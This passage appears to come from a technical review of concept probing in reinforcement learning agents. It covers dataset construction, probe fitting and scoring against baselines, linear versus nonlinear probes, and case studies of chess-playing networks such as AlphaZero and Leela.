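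A third approach is to construct the examples. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They generated 2,500 boards for each concept. They made positive examples by placing a known pattern on an empty board and adding random enemy pieces. The negative examples kept the same overall statistics but scattered the pattern's pieces, so a probe couldn't succeed just by counting pieces.

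In a simulator, engineers could set the pole's angle and velocity independently, which would stop a probe from inferring one from the other. But they should avoid states that the agent could never reach, where its activations may mean little. If the agent has memory, they also have to give it a plausible history leading up to each state.

A dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative examples can make a probe look more useful than it would be in operation. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time on both dangerous and safe states, and 1% of real states are dangerous. Out of 10,000 states, it will flag 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also 495 safe ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. These false alarms matter little when the aim is to learn what the network represents, but they are a serious problem if engineers want to use the probe as a monitor.

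The Sokoban researchers kept the natural imbalance between labels and used the *F1 score* instead, which is high only when a probe finds most examples of a class and raises few false alarms. Most squares had the label "never", and a probe on the raw observation learned to predict it almost every time. For predicting the agent's steps, this probe scored 0.90 on "never" but zero on three of the four directions. The failure showed in its average over the five classes, which was about 0.23.

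### Data from control systems

A simulated robot may record its state 50 times a second, so neighbouring records are nearly identical. If engineers assign individual time steps to the fitting and test sets at random, almost every test example will have a near-copy in the fitting set. They should assign whole episodes instead. In the Sokoban study, the two sets also used different puzzles, with 3,000 episodes for fitting and 1,000 for testing. For a plant that runs continuously, engineers can split the record into long blocks and discard some data between them.

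McGrath and colleagues split their data by position rather than by game. For continuous concepts this probably did little harm, because they drew 160,000 positions from 100,000 games, fewer than two per game on average. Hammersborg and Strümke kept a tenth of all positions and don't mention splitting them by game, so similar positions from one game could more easily have ended up on both sides of the split.

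Labelling nearly identical states also wastes labels. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) trained agents to act on human-readable concepts while trying to use as few labels as possible. They accepted states for labelling at random instead of taking every one in sequence. In the key-and-door task, skipping this step raised the error in the predicted concepts from 5% to 20%.

They also trained several concept predictors and requested labels for the states on which the predictors disagreed most. With both techniques, and by collecting new states as the agent improved, they needed at most 500 labelled states in each of their three simpler tasks, compared with one to four million for an existing method. Engineers could do the same when experts have to label a probe's examples by hand. The test set should still be a random sample, because states chosen for disagreement are harder than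 usual.

Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from 2024, label concepts from images. Its error rate was 13% in a simple grid world and 87% in Pong, where some concepts require comparing several frames. Newer models are far more capable, but engineers should still check a sample of automatic labels by hand, since a probe may learn the labeller's mistakes.

A competent agent rarely gets into danger, so its ordinary runs contain few of the states that matter most for safety. In simulation, engineers can start episodes close to a limit, disturb the agent while it acts, or let an earlier checkpoint reach a dangerous state and then give the agent control. On a real plant, they can feed the agent sensor records of past incidents offline and save its activations. They should report the probe's score on dangerous states separately. If these states make up one time step in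 a thousand, a probe can fail on all of them and still be right 99.9% of the time.

Finally, engineers have to check that simulated labels match the real system, since Hammersborg and Strümke warn that subtle features of synthetic data can interfere with concept detection. For foot contact, engineers could put a force sensor in a real robot's foot, reproduce its movements in the simulator and compare the two sets of labels. They should check timing as well as overall agreement, because at 50 steps a second, a sensor that responds 40 milliseconds late shifts every label by two steps.

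Friction is harder to check. The simulator's coefficient is a setting in a simplified model of contact, and a real floor with dust and wet patches may have no single corresponding value. Engineers could instead use a concept they can measure both in the simulator and on a real floor, such as whether the foot slipped more than a centimetre during a step.

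## Fitting the probe and scoring it against baselines

Once engineers have labelled examples, fitting a probe is ordinary regression. Interpreting its score is harder, because a probe can score well on a network that has learned nothing about the concept and poorly on one that encodes it completely.

### From activations to a score

McGrath and colleagues' procedure for AlphaZero, which Hammersborg and Strümke reused for their small chess agents, needs few changes for a controller:

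1. Freeze the network so that fitting the probe cannot alter it.
2. Run the labelled examples through the network and save each layer's activations. If the agent has memory, replay whole episodes in order.
3. For each layer, fit a probe at several strengths of the penalty described below.
4. Keep the strength that scores best on validation data, a separate set of examples.
5. Score that probe on test data that played no part in steps 3 and 4.
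6. Repeat all this for every saved checkpoint.

The result is a grid of scores by layer and checkpoint, which McGrath and colleagues call a "what-when-where plot".

For a continuous concept, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds a constant. If z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant, the prediction is

ĉ = w·z + b

For a binary concept, the prediction is σ(w·z + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure then looks for the weights that minimise

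(1/N) Σ (ĉₙ − cₙ)² + λ (Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

The first term is the average squared error over N examples. The second is the *L1 penalty*, which grows with the absolute size of every weight and so drives most of them to exactly zero. The number λ sets the penalty's strength.

The probe needs a penalty because a layer may have more activations than there are examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) probed an image network without a penalty for 148 kinds of object, such as dogs and cars, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without for each. All 148 probes sorted their own fitting pictures perfectly, but their average accuracy on new pictures was 81%. The perfect fit is due more to geometry than to the network, because with 99 or more activations, a weighted sum can almost always split 100 pictures into any two groups, including groups chosen by coin flips.

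The L1 penalty can also make a probe understate what a network represents. McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a set of 64 activations, one per square, marks where the opponent's queen can be captured. A probe under a strong penalty may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the rest, so it scores below 1 even though the network has all the information. The same problem could arise with a controller that uses camera input, if its activations mark the position of a pole's tip on a grid.

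McGrath and colleagues tried λ values of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for continuous concepts, and 0.01 and 0.1 for binary ones. Hammersborg and Strümke used 0.01 throughout. These values don't carry over to other tasks, because the right λ depends on units. Switching a concept from metres to millimetres multiplies the squared errors by a million but the weights by only a thousand, so the same λ is effectively a thousand times weaker. It is safer to rescale the concept and the activations to a standard spread first and then search a wide range. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a search over both the penalty and the learning rate. It is better to leave the constant b out of the penalty, because penalising it pulls predictions towards zero, which is a poor guess for a temperature that averages 80 degrees.

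Engineers who plan to alter the activations later might choose the penalty strength λ that makes interventions work best, instead of the one that gives the best predictions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) suggests this choice, and reports that probes without a penalty favour features that fail when researchers intervene on them.

For continuous concepts, the score is r², the share of the concept's variance that the probe explains on test data:

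r² = 1 − Σ(cₙ − ĉₙ)² / Σ(cₙ − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the concept's average. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and one that does worse than the average scores below 0. For binary concepts on balanced data, the score is

corrected accuracy = 2 × (fraction correct) − 1

so a probe that is right 75% of the time scores 0.5. Both chess papers print this formula with a slip. The version in McGrath and colleagues' paper omits the division by the number of positions, so a perfect probe on 1,000 positions would score 1,999. Hammersborg and Strümke's adds up the differences between predictions and labels, so a perfect probe would score −1. Anyone who copies the formulas into code should correct them.

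Small differences between scores may be noise. On 1,000 independent test examples, a probe that only guesses will usually score between −0.06 and 0.06. Consecutive time steps from a controller are not independent, so the real spread is wider. Refitting the probe on several different splits of the episodes gives a better estimate of that spread.

Some layers are too large to probe whole. Alain and Bengio mention an image network whose early layers have a few million activations, so a single probe would take up several gigabytes. They suggest fitting the probe on a fixed random subset of the activations, or averaging each image feature over all or part of the picture. For a camera-based controller, the random subset is usually better because averaging over the whole picture would erase the position of what the engineers want to find.

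### What the layers add to the raw input

Take a pendulum that a motor has to swing up: a point mass of 1 kg on a rod of 1 m, with gravity rounded to 10. Let θ be its angle from upright and ω its angular speed. Its energy is

E = ½ω² + 10cosθ

The pendulum's energy is −10 when it hangs at rest and 10 when it is balanced at the top. An engineer would design a swing-up controller to push with the motion when the energy is below 10 and against it when the energy is above 10, so it is natural to ask whether a learned controller represents energy. Suppose the controller's inputs are cosθ, sinθ and ω.

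The first baseline is the same linear probe fitted to those three inputs. Suppose the test states spread θ evenly over the circle and ω evenly from −8 to 8, independently of each other. The term ½ω² then has a variance of about 91, and 10cosθ has a variance of 50. The probe can fit 10cosθ exactly because cosθ is one of its inputs. It can't explain any of the variance in ½ω², because ω² is the same for swings in either direction and a linear function of ω can't capture that. Its r² is therefore 50/(91 + 50), or about 0.35.

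Suppose a probe on one layer of the trained controller scores 0.40 and a probe on a later layer scores 0.95. (Both scores are invented.) The first score is only 0.05 above the baseline, a gain of about 7% of the variance that the raw inputs left unexplained. Without the baseline, it could be mistaken for a partial representation of energy. That probe's typical error is about 9 units, nearly half the energy difference between hanging and balancing. The later layer accounts for about 92% of the variance that the inputs left unexplained, with a typical error of 2.7 units.

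The score of 0.40 is ambiguous, like the score for the composite danger rating. The weaker layer may carry cosθ forward and almost nothing else, or it may encode 62% of the variance in ½ω² and none of cosθ. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate probe for each term.

A probe on a later layer can score higher than a probe on the input, even though no layer adds information about the concept. Two states that produce the same input also produce the same activations in every layer, so a distinction missing from the input can't reappear later. This is the *data processing inequality*, I(c; z) ≤ I(c; x), where c is the concept, z the activations, x the input, and I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. For an agent with memory, x is everything it has observed so far.

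But a layer can make information easier to use. Suppose a layer replaces ω with ω² and passes cosθ along. It loses the direction of the swing, so it contains less information than the input. Yet energy is now a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, and the linear probe's r² rises from 0.35 to 1. A gain over the raw-input baseline therefore means that the layers have computed part of the concept.

An experiment with a small agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, shows how much this baseline can change a conclusion. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted with high accuracy which goals it was likely to be pursuing. Probes on the raw observation did just as well, because the surroundings and inventory usually make it clear what to do next. The high scores were therefore no evidence that the agent represents goals, and little evidence that it doesn't, since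 the baseline left little room for the activations to do better. A stronger test would use situations that look the same but in which the agent might be pursuing different goals.

The Sokoban agent, whose probes predicted where it would step next, is the opposite case. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probes given one square at a time had an average F1 score of about 0.85 on the agent's last layer and 0.23 on the raw observation. When the probes were also given the eight neighbouring squares, the raw-observation baseline doubled to 0.46, while the agent's score rose only to 0.90. The extra squares helped the baseline a lot because a probe on the raw board has to compute the route from the squares it is given, whereas the agent's activations for a single square already contained most of the information needed to predict the step.

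### Untrained networks

A weakness of the raw-input baseline is that the pendulum probe has only three inputs, while a layer may have hundreds of activations. Even a network with random weights turns a few inputs into many different combinations, some of which may happen to be useful.

Energy is a good example. Many networks use *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose an untrained layer contains one unit that outputs ω when ω is positive and another that outputs −ω when ω is negative. Their sum is |ω|, the speed regardless of direction. That isn't ω², but over this range a straight line in |ω| explains 94% of the variance of ω². If the probe can also read cosθ, its r² is 0.96:

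| What the linear probe receives | r² for energy |
|---|---|
| cosθ, sinθ and ω (the raw inputs) | 0.35 |
| cosθ and two ReLU units that respond to ω | 0.96 |
| cosθ and ω² | 1.00 |

So the invented score of 0.95, though far above 0.35, may not be a result of training at all. A real untrained layer is unlikely to contain exactly these two units, but a wide one contains many units that switch on at different points, and a probe can combine them into a curve. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can read almost any smooth quantity from a wide enough random layer this way. This matches what Alain and Bengio saw in their untrained digit-recognition network, where most of the improvement came at the first ReLU.

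An untrained network can do well for reasons other than random mixing. Hammersborg and Strümke think their 6x6 chess agent owed its early scores partly to *skip connections*, which copy a layer's input past the layer and so carry the board position deep into the network.

The second baseline is therefore an untrained copy of the network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) shows how this baseline can prevent probe scores from being mistaken for evidence of learned chemical knowledge. Linear probes could read several chemical properties from a learned policy that builds molecules step by step. But the drug-likeness probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained network with the same architecture. On molecular size and weight, the untrained network did slightly better than the trained one.

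One untrained copy is not enough as a baseline, because random weights vary in how useful they are. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) examines DreamerV3, a world model, trained on video of a simulated pendulum. The researchers extracted from the model's internal state a single number that should stay constant as the pendulum swings without friction, and measured its correlation with the true energy. The correlation was between 0.967 and 0.975 in three trained models, and between 0.17 and 0.91 in six untrained ones. A comparison with only one untrained copy could therefore have suggested that training accounted for nearly all of the correlation or rather little of it, depending on which copy was used.

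*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. It compares the trained network's score with the scores of many randomised networks of the same design and measures how far outside their range it falls. It argues that comparing only with guessing confuses what the network computes with what was already in the input. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) refines the controls by keeping one property of the trained weights and randomising the rest. For a controller, engineers could shuffle the trained weights within each layer. Each layer would keep the same set of weights, so any difference in score must come from how training arranged them.

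Even if the untrained copies do as well as the trained network, the policy may still depend on the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) found in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* that subtracting the untrained network's score did not help them predict which concepts mattered for playing strength. Other tests are needed to determine whether the policy uses a concept.

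### Random labels and control tasks

A third baseline keeps the trained network but replaces the labels with random values. McGrath and colleagues gave each position a random number as its "concept". Hammersborg and Strümke used random binary labels, and their probes scored about 0 on these in every layer.

This check catches mistakes in the procedure, such as scoring the probe on the data used to fit it. Another common mistake is putting parts of the same episode in both the fitting and test data. Engineers can make the check more sensitive to this by giving every time step in an episode the same random label. If the probe then scores above 0 on the test data, some episodes were probably split this way.

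A random-label baseline can't show that a probe is too powerful if every test example gets its own random label. Nothing in the activations predicts those labels, so any probe, however powerful, scores about 0.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a *control task* to measure a probe's power. They were probing a language model for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Many words occur in both the fitting and test data, so a probe that can recognise individual words and memorise their labels will do well on the control task. They called the real score minus the control score *selectivity*.

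A linear probe predicted the real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random ones with 71.2%. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two were nearly tied on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising words. Limiting it to ten hidden units cut its accuracy on the random task to 80.6%, while its accuracy on the real task only fell to 97.2%. Dropout, a popular way of restraining neural networks by randomly switching off units during fitting, didn't reliably help.

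Selectivity can also change how layers compare. With a linear probe, the language model's first layer scored 97.2% on the real task and the second scored 96.6%, but the second was more selective, at 31.4 points against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

Later work found problems with control tasks. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the best possible model for such a task purely memorises, so the task looks little like real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method that other tests had shown to be the most selective of those compared was the least selective by the control-task measure, with a control score of 74%. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. Selectivity is a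 useful warning about a probe's capacity to memorise, but ranking probes by it alone would be a mistake.

Control tasks also need some adapting for agents, because a pendulum's state, unlike a word, almost never repeats exactly. Episodes do follow a similar course, however. In most successful swing-ups, the pendulum's energy starts at −10 and ends near 10. If an agent's memory tracks elapsed time, even roughly, a probe can estimate the energy from that time without using any information about the pendulum's state.

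*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models, where a probe might detect how far along a chain of reasoning the model is. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in the chain. For the pendulum, this means exchanging energy labels between episodes at the same time step, so the labels still rise over the episode but no longer match the individual states. If a probe reaches an r² of 0.90 on the real labels and 0.85 on the shuffled ones, nearly all of its score could come from detecting elapsed time.

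Engineers can also vary how many examples they fit the probe on. Hewitt and Liang mention earlier work by Zhang and Bowman in which small fitting sets separated trained networks from random ones. The pendulum example suggests why small sets might do this. If a trained layer has a single activation for energy, a probe needs only a few examples to find it. A probe on an untrained layer has to build a curve from many units and needs more examples to set their weights. The two probes might both score 0.96 with 50,000 examples but differ widely with 50.

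None of these baselines detects a confounder. After fitting ordinary probes, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted a second set, using as positive examples only pictures that the first probes had mistaken for the object. The second "horse" probe, for example, was fitted without any pictures of horses. These probes were right 74% of the time on real test pictures, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. They must have relied on things that tend to appear with the object, and the ordinary probes probably did too, since the two sets of weights pointed in similar directions. Held-out pictures did not reveal this because the same things appear with the object in them.

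### Choosing between linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe can transform and multiply activations as well as add them. A small neural network trained on the pendulum's three raw inputs would soon learn to square ω, and its r² for energy would be close to 1. The same would be true on any layer that retains both ω and cosθ. Such a probe can show that the information is still present, but not that the controller has computed energy, because the probe can compute energy itself.

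*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much a nonlinear probe can recover after linearly predictable information is removed. The researchers took networks that represent molecules and removed from their activations everything that a linear function of the molecule's elemental composition could predict. They then probed the remainder for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe had an r² of about 0, as expected, but a probe made of many decision trees scored between 0.68 and 0.95 by combining the remaining nonlinear traces of composition.

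Conversely, a linear probe can miss a concept that the network encodes. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed a chess position from 768 binary numbers to 32 activations and reconstructed it almost perfectly. Throughout training, they probed for two simple facts: whether White has a queen, and whether a white queen stands on its starting square.

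In the 32-activation layer, the linear probe's accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell during training. In the reconstructed position, accuracy kept rising or stayed at 100%. The autoencoder builds its reconstruction only from those 32 activations, so they must still have contained the facts about the queen, but the network had come to encode them in a form that a weighted sum could not decode. A probe with two small hidden layers followed the true trend much better.

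This is a clean demonstration because the reconstruction proves what the compressed layer contains. Pálsson and Björnsson call the setting somewhat contrived, and few controllers have to compress 768 numbers into 32 and recover them all. But small policy networks and compact world models do compress their inputs, so a drop in a linear probe's score during their training is poor evidence that the agent is forgetting something. The same caution applies to language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

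Researchers still disagree about whether to use simple or powerful probes. Some prefer simple probes so that a high score reflects what the network has computed rather than what the probe has learned. Others prefer powerful probes because they want to measure how much information is there, which a weak probe underestimates. A linear probe is the better default for checking a controller, since engineers want to know whether the network itself has worked out what an expert would. But if a linear probe fails, that result alone should not be taken as proof that the network lacks the concept.

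A nonlinear probe for that second look should be no more flexible than necessary. Two networks can compute the same thing while mixing and scaling their activations differently, so *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes choosing a family of probes that such changes leave the same. Probes that use the activations together with all their squares and pairwise products meet this requirement and would suit the pendulum well. They need 152 terms for a layer of 16 activations but would need about 134 million for one of AlphaZero's layers, so the approach only works for small layers or after reducing the number of activations.

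The baselines have to use the same kind of probe as the hidden layers. A probe that includes squares and products of its inputs scores 1 on the pendulum's raw inputs, so even a perfect score on a hidden layer would show no gain. Comparing a nonlinear probe on the activations with a linear probe on the inputs would credit the network with the squaring that the probe did.

Powerful probes are most useful when the sensors leave something out. Suppose the pendulum controller sees one sharp still image at each step and never receives ω. In the states described above, angle and speed are independent, so the image reveals cosθ and nothing about ½ω². No probe on a single image can exceed an r² of 0.35, even with more power or more data. If a probe on the controller's memory reaches 0.80 in such states, the memory must contain information from earlier images. Engineers can estimate the best possible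 score by fitting a powerful model directly to a sequence of recent images. Pálsson and Björnsson describe this kind of upper bound but warn that estimating it may take as much data as training the original network. If the bound is low, the camera or its frame rate is the limitation, and more training won't help the controller represent energy.

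## Comparing the results with domain knowledge: evidence from chess

Much of the evidence on concept probing in reinforcement learning agents comes from board games, where researchers can compare the results with exact rules and extensive expert knowledge. The rules of chess define exactly when a king is in check, and players have spent centuries working out what else matters. On a small enough board, a computer can even find perfect play. Hammersborg and Strümke built the full tree of possible games for their 4x5 board and found that a game without mistakes ends in a draw. Engineers seldom have a reference this good, so a probe result that is hard to interpret in chess will be harder to interpret in an industrial plant or a vehicle.

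### Reading a grid of scores

A what-when-where plot shows the scores for one concept at every layer and checkpoint. This small version uses invented numbers:

| Training steps | Raw input | Layer 2 | Layer 10 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 32,000 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Each column shows how training changed one layer. Layer 10's score rises from 0.22 to 0.90, so most of its final score comes from training. The raw-input column never changes because the board input doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

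Each row shows how the score changes with depth. In the fully trained network, it rises from 0.20 on the input to 0.90 at layer 10, so the first ten layers compute most of the concept. The score then falls to 0.35. If every cell contained 0.90, including the raw input, the probe could read the concept directly from the board, and the grid would give no evidence of learning.

McGrath and colleagues used the same positions and fitting procedure in every cell of the AlphaZero grids, so comparisons between cells are fair. They also trained AlphaZero a second time from a different random start and got very similar grids.

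Probe accuracy rises with depth partly because the network is designed so that each layer combines information only from nearby squares. It takes several layers to connect a bishop in one corner with a queen in the opposite one. A probe for "the player can capture the queen" can therefore detect only short-range captures in the first layers, but it can also detect longer ones in later layers.

### Two small chess agents

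Hammersborg and Strümke trained their 4x5 agent for 100 iterations of 250 games each and their 6x6 agent for 400 iterations of 500 games. They probed both for four concepts:

| Concept | 4x5 agent | 6x6 agent |
|---|---|---|
| material_advantage (has more pieces than the opponent) | Appeared first | Decodable before training |
| threat_opp_queen (can capture the opponent's queen) | Appeared after about 30 iterations | Appeared during training, mainly in the first layers |
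| has_mate_threat (checkmate is available) | Appeared after about 50 iterations | Decodable before training |
| in_check (is in check) | Weak throughout | Weak at first, then rose throughout training, mainly in the last layers |

They attribute the order in which the 4x5 agent learns concepts to how a beginner wins. At first the agent moves almost at random and wins only by accidental checkmate. A player with more pieces controls more squares, which makes a lucky checkmate more likely. The queen controls more squares than any other piece, so threats to it would be the next useful thing to detect.

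This is plausible, but the order could also reflect how easily a linear probe can read each concept. In AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues could read each side's piece count from the raw input and from every layer, but could read the difference between the two counts only after training. That difference is a weighted sum of the same inputs, so the information was available from the beginning, but the L1 penalty had stopped the probe from using enough of the board at once. A rising score for material may therefore mean that the network has gathered the count into fewer activations. Hammersborg and Strümke report no raw-input baseline, which would have helped show whether this happened in their agents.

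The weak score for being in check surprised the researchers, because a player in check has very few legal moves and the 4x5 agent had settled on drawing nearly every game, which is optimal. They suggest that the score is weak because the ratio of legal to illegal moves is smaller on this board than on larger ones, but they didn't test this. The 4x5 network also has half as many feature detectors per layer as the 6x6 network, has no skip connections, and trained on an eighth as many games. It may encode check in a form that a linear probe misses, or it may not need the concept, since the agent's search procedure follows the rules and can discard illegal moves itself. Training the larger network on the 4x5 board would separate the effect of the board from that of the network.

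In a third case, Hammersborg and Strümke's later study, *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), probed Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, at 12 checkpoints. On the full 8x8 board, being in check was the first concept to become strongly decodable, followed by threats to either side's queen. This fits the idea that board size matters, but Leela's network is also much larger and has skip connections. The results do show that chess doesn't fix the order in which concepts appear.

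Hammersborg and Strümke attribute the 6x6 network's early scores to its size and skip connections. This explanation is convincing for material advantage, because a probe can count the pieces. The scores for mate threats are harder to explain, because whether a checkmate is available depends on how the pieces interact. Players who can deliver checkmate may usually have more pieces, in which case a probe that only counts pieces would score well on both concepts, even with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. To rule this out, the researchers would have to test the mate-threat probe on positions where both sides have equal material.

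### What AlphaZero learned, and when

AlphaZero's grids cover many more concepts. The broadest is Stockfish's total score, which combines everything in the engine's evaluation of a position. Probes could barely predict this score during the first 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps onward, probes applied after ten layers of the network explained more than 75% of its variance.

Probe accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 training steps, and AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time. When White opens by advancing the king's pawn two squares, Black has 20 possible replies, four of which are standard. Before training, the network assigned these four a combined probability of about 20%, as random choice would. Their total rose to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

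McGrath and colleagues also had an expert judge the agent's progress from its games. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied 100 games between each pair of successive checkpoints before he saw any of the measurements. He thought the version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 because it assessed the value of the pieces well, and that the version at 64,000 steps improved mainly in assessing king safety. One expert's impressions are limited evidence, but they are independent of the probes. Engineers could similarly ask an experienced operator to compare runs from two checkpoints of a controller before the operator sees the probe scores.

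The score for mate threats rose all the way through AlphaZero's network. A mate threat here means the opponent could deliver checkmate on the next move, so the network computes some consequences of moves the opponent has not yet made.

Some of the experts' concepts never became decodable. The number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop scored poorly even at its peak, and a few concepts stayed near zero at every layer and training step. A disproportionate number of these concepts involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the L1 penalty is responsible, because a pawn concept usually depends on many pieces at once. However, Hammersborg and Strümke could decode one pawn concept in Leela, whether a player had two pawns on the same file, most strongly from the early layers.

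For a third group of concepts, probe accuracy peaked in an early layer and fell sharply in later ones. This group included Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (the value of particular combinations of pieces). McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers may use the information and then discard it, or may encode it in a nonlinear form. In either case, someone who probed only the last layer would wrongly conclude that AlphaZero had never computed these concepts.

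### What the largest errors have in common

A probe's errors can be as informative as its score. McGrath and colleagues probed layer 10 of the fully trained network for Stockfish's total score, then examined the 0.05% of test positions with the largest errors, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, often without giving up anything in return.

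The difference comes from how the two programs search. Stockfish's formula scores the pieces as they stand, so Black still gets credit for a queen that is about to be captured. This is not a problem for Stockfish, because its search continues through a sequence of captures before it applies the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through such a sequence, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The probe reads the network's activations, so it predicts a score that already reflects the loss of the queen.

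McGrath and colleagues say this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried. They don't say how often White can capture the queen in ordinary test positions, but even if it were half the time, all 12 positions would allow it by chance only once in 4,096 attempts. A better reason for caution is that they spotted the pattern after looking at the positions, and any 12 positions are likely to have something in common. They could test the pattern by collecting new positions in which White can take the queen and checking whether the probe again favours White too much.

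The same analysis would work for a controller. Suppose a probe predicts an engineer's danger score for a car, and its predictions are far too low mainly when the car ahead is signalling a turn. The engineer's formula may leave out the signal, while the network uses it to predict that the road will clear. If the predictions are too low mainly on wet roads, the network may lack information about the road surface. The errors are systematic in both cases, but the engineer should revise the formula in the first and the agent in the second. The probe's errors alone don't show whether the formula or the agent is at fault, so someone has to examine the situations in which they occur.

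### Do deep layers become "alien"?

Some researchers draw more dramatic conclusions from a decline in later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a chess-playing transformer, a network that processes its input as a sequence of symbols called tokens. The 18-layer, 270-million-parameter model plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in the opponent's territory).

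Accuracy reached about 85% in early layers, but by layer 15 it had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%. Guessing gives 50%, so this is a fall in corrected accuracy from about 0.70 to between 0 and 0.30. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations" as the network optimises for winning.

One problem is the placement of the probes. The network receives the board as text, followed by a token for the move under consideration, and two of the three probes read only the activations at that final token. Yet some of the concepts describe moves, such as advancing the pawns on the left side of the board. If the token stands for such a pawn move, a probe can guess the label from the move without any information about the board. This would be easiest in the early layers, which have done little to transform the token. The decline across layers would then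 mean that later layers replace the identity of the move with an assessment of it.

A probe on the move token before the first layer would test this explanation. If it also scored about 80%, the high early scores would not be evidence of strategic understanding. Lomasov and colleagues report no such raw-input baseline, and no controls with an untrained network or random labels.

The third probe read all 79 tokens but scored lowest, between 57% and 67% on standard chess. Its input included everything the other two probes read, so the low scores probably reflect difficulty in fitting it rather than missing information. There were only 1,500 standard chess examples in total, while each token has 1,024 activations. Low scores from probes fitted to so little data are weak evidence that a layer lacks a concept.

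#### Memorised patterns

Lomasov and colleagues also argue that the network relies on memorised patterns. They tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces behind the pawns and so makes memorised openings useless. Expert players labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes fitted to standard chess did worse on these positions for every concept and with every method.

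The paper describes the drop as 10–20%, but the accuracies it reports fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. With 40 positive and 40 negative examples, chance could shift a score of 70% by about 10 points in either direction. Accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, which suggests a real effect on average, but shuffling the pieces may not be the cause, because the new positions also came from different games and a separate round of labelling.

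For several concepts, probes fitted and tested only on Chess960 did even worse than those transferred from standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the network to interpret. A simpler explanation is that the probes had too few examples, since setting aside a fifth of the data for testing left only 32 positive examples for fitting each probe.

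The network itself reportedly plays much worse in Chess960, but the published evidence comes from a smaller model. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which introduced the network, reports that the rating of a version with 9 million parameters fell from 2054 to 1539.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network in a similar way. In Chess960, 99.36% of its moves were legal. On the playing site Lichess, it ranked above 48.5% of players in standard chess and 42.9% in Chess960. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it fell from third of six in standard chess to fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish's search is unaffected. Their results indicate that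 the rules transfer almost completely to the new positions but strategy transfers only partly.

#### More ordinary explanations

Research on Leela shows that the late layers of a strong chess network can contain familiar concepts. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation into features, each active on only a few squares, and compared some of them with explicit chess rules. When one feature in layer 14 was active on a square, that square was the destination of the network's preferred move 99% of the time. When another feature, in layer 13, was active on a square, the player's queen or rook could give check there about 65% of the time. Lin and colleagues chose these features as examples, so the results don't show how much of the late layers can be interpreted.

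Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations of each layer of another Leela network directly to the network's output stage, to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. Playing strength rose from 1082 rating points after layer 10 to 2268 for the full network. They then calculated how the moves favoured at each layer would change Stockfish's scores for particular concepts. Later layers favoured moves that kept the player's own king safe over moves that attacked the opponent's. Any chess player would recognise that preference, so late layers can greatly improve play without their preferences becoming unfamiliar to human players.

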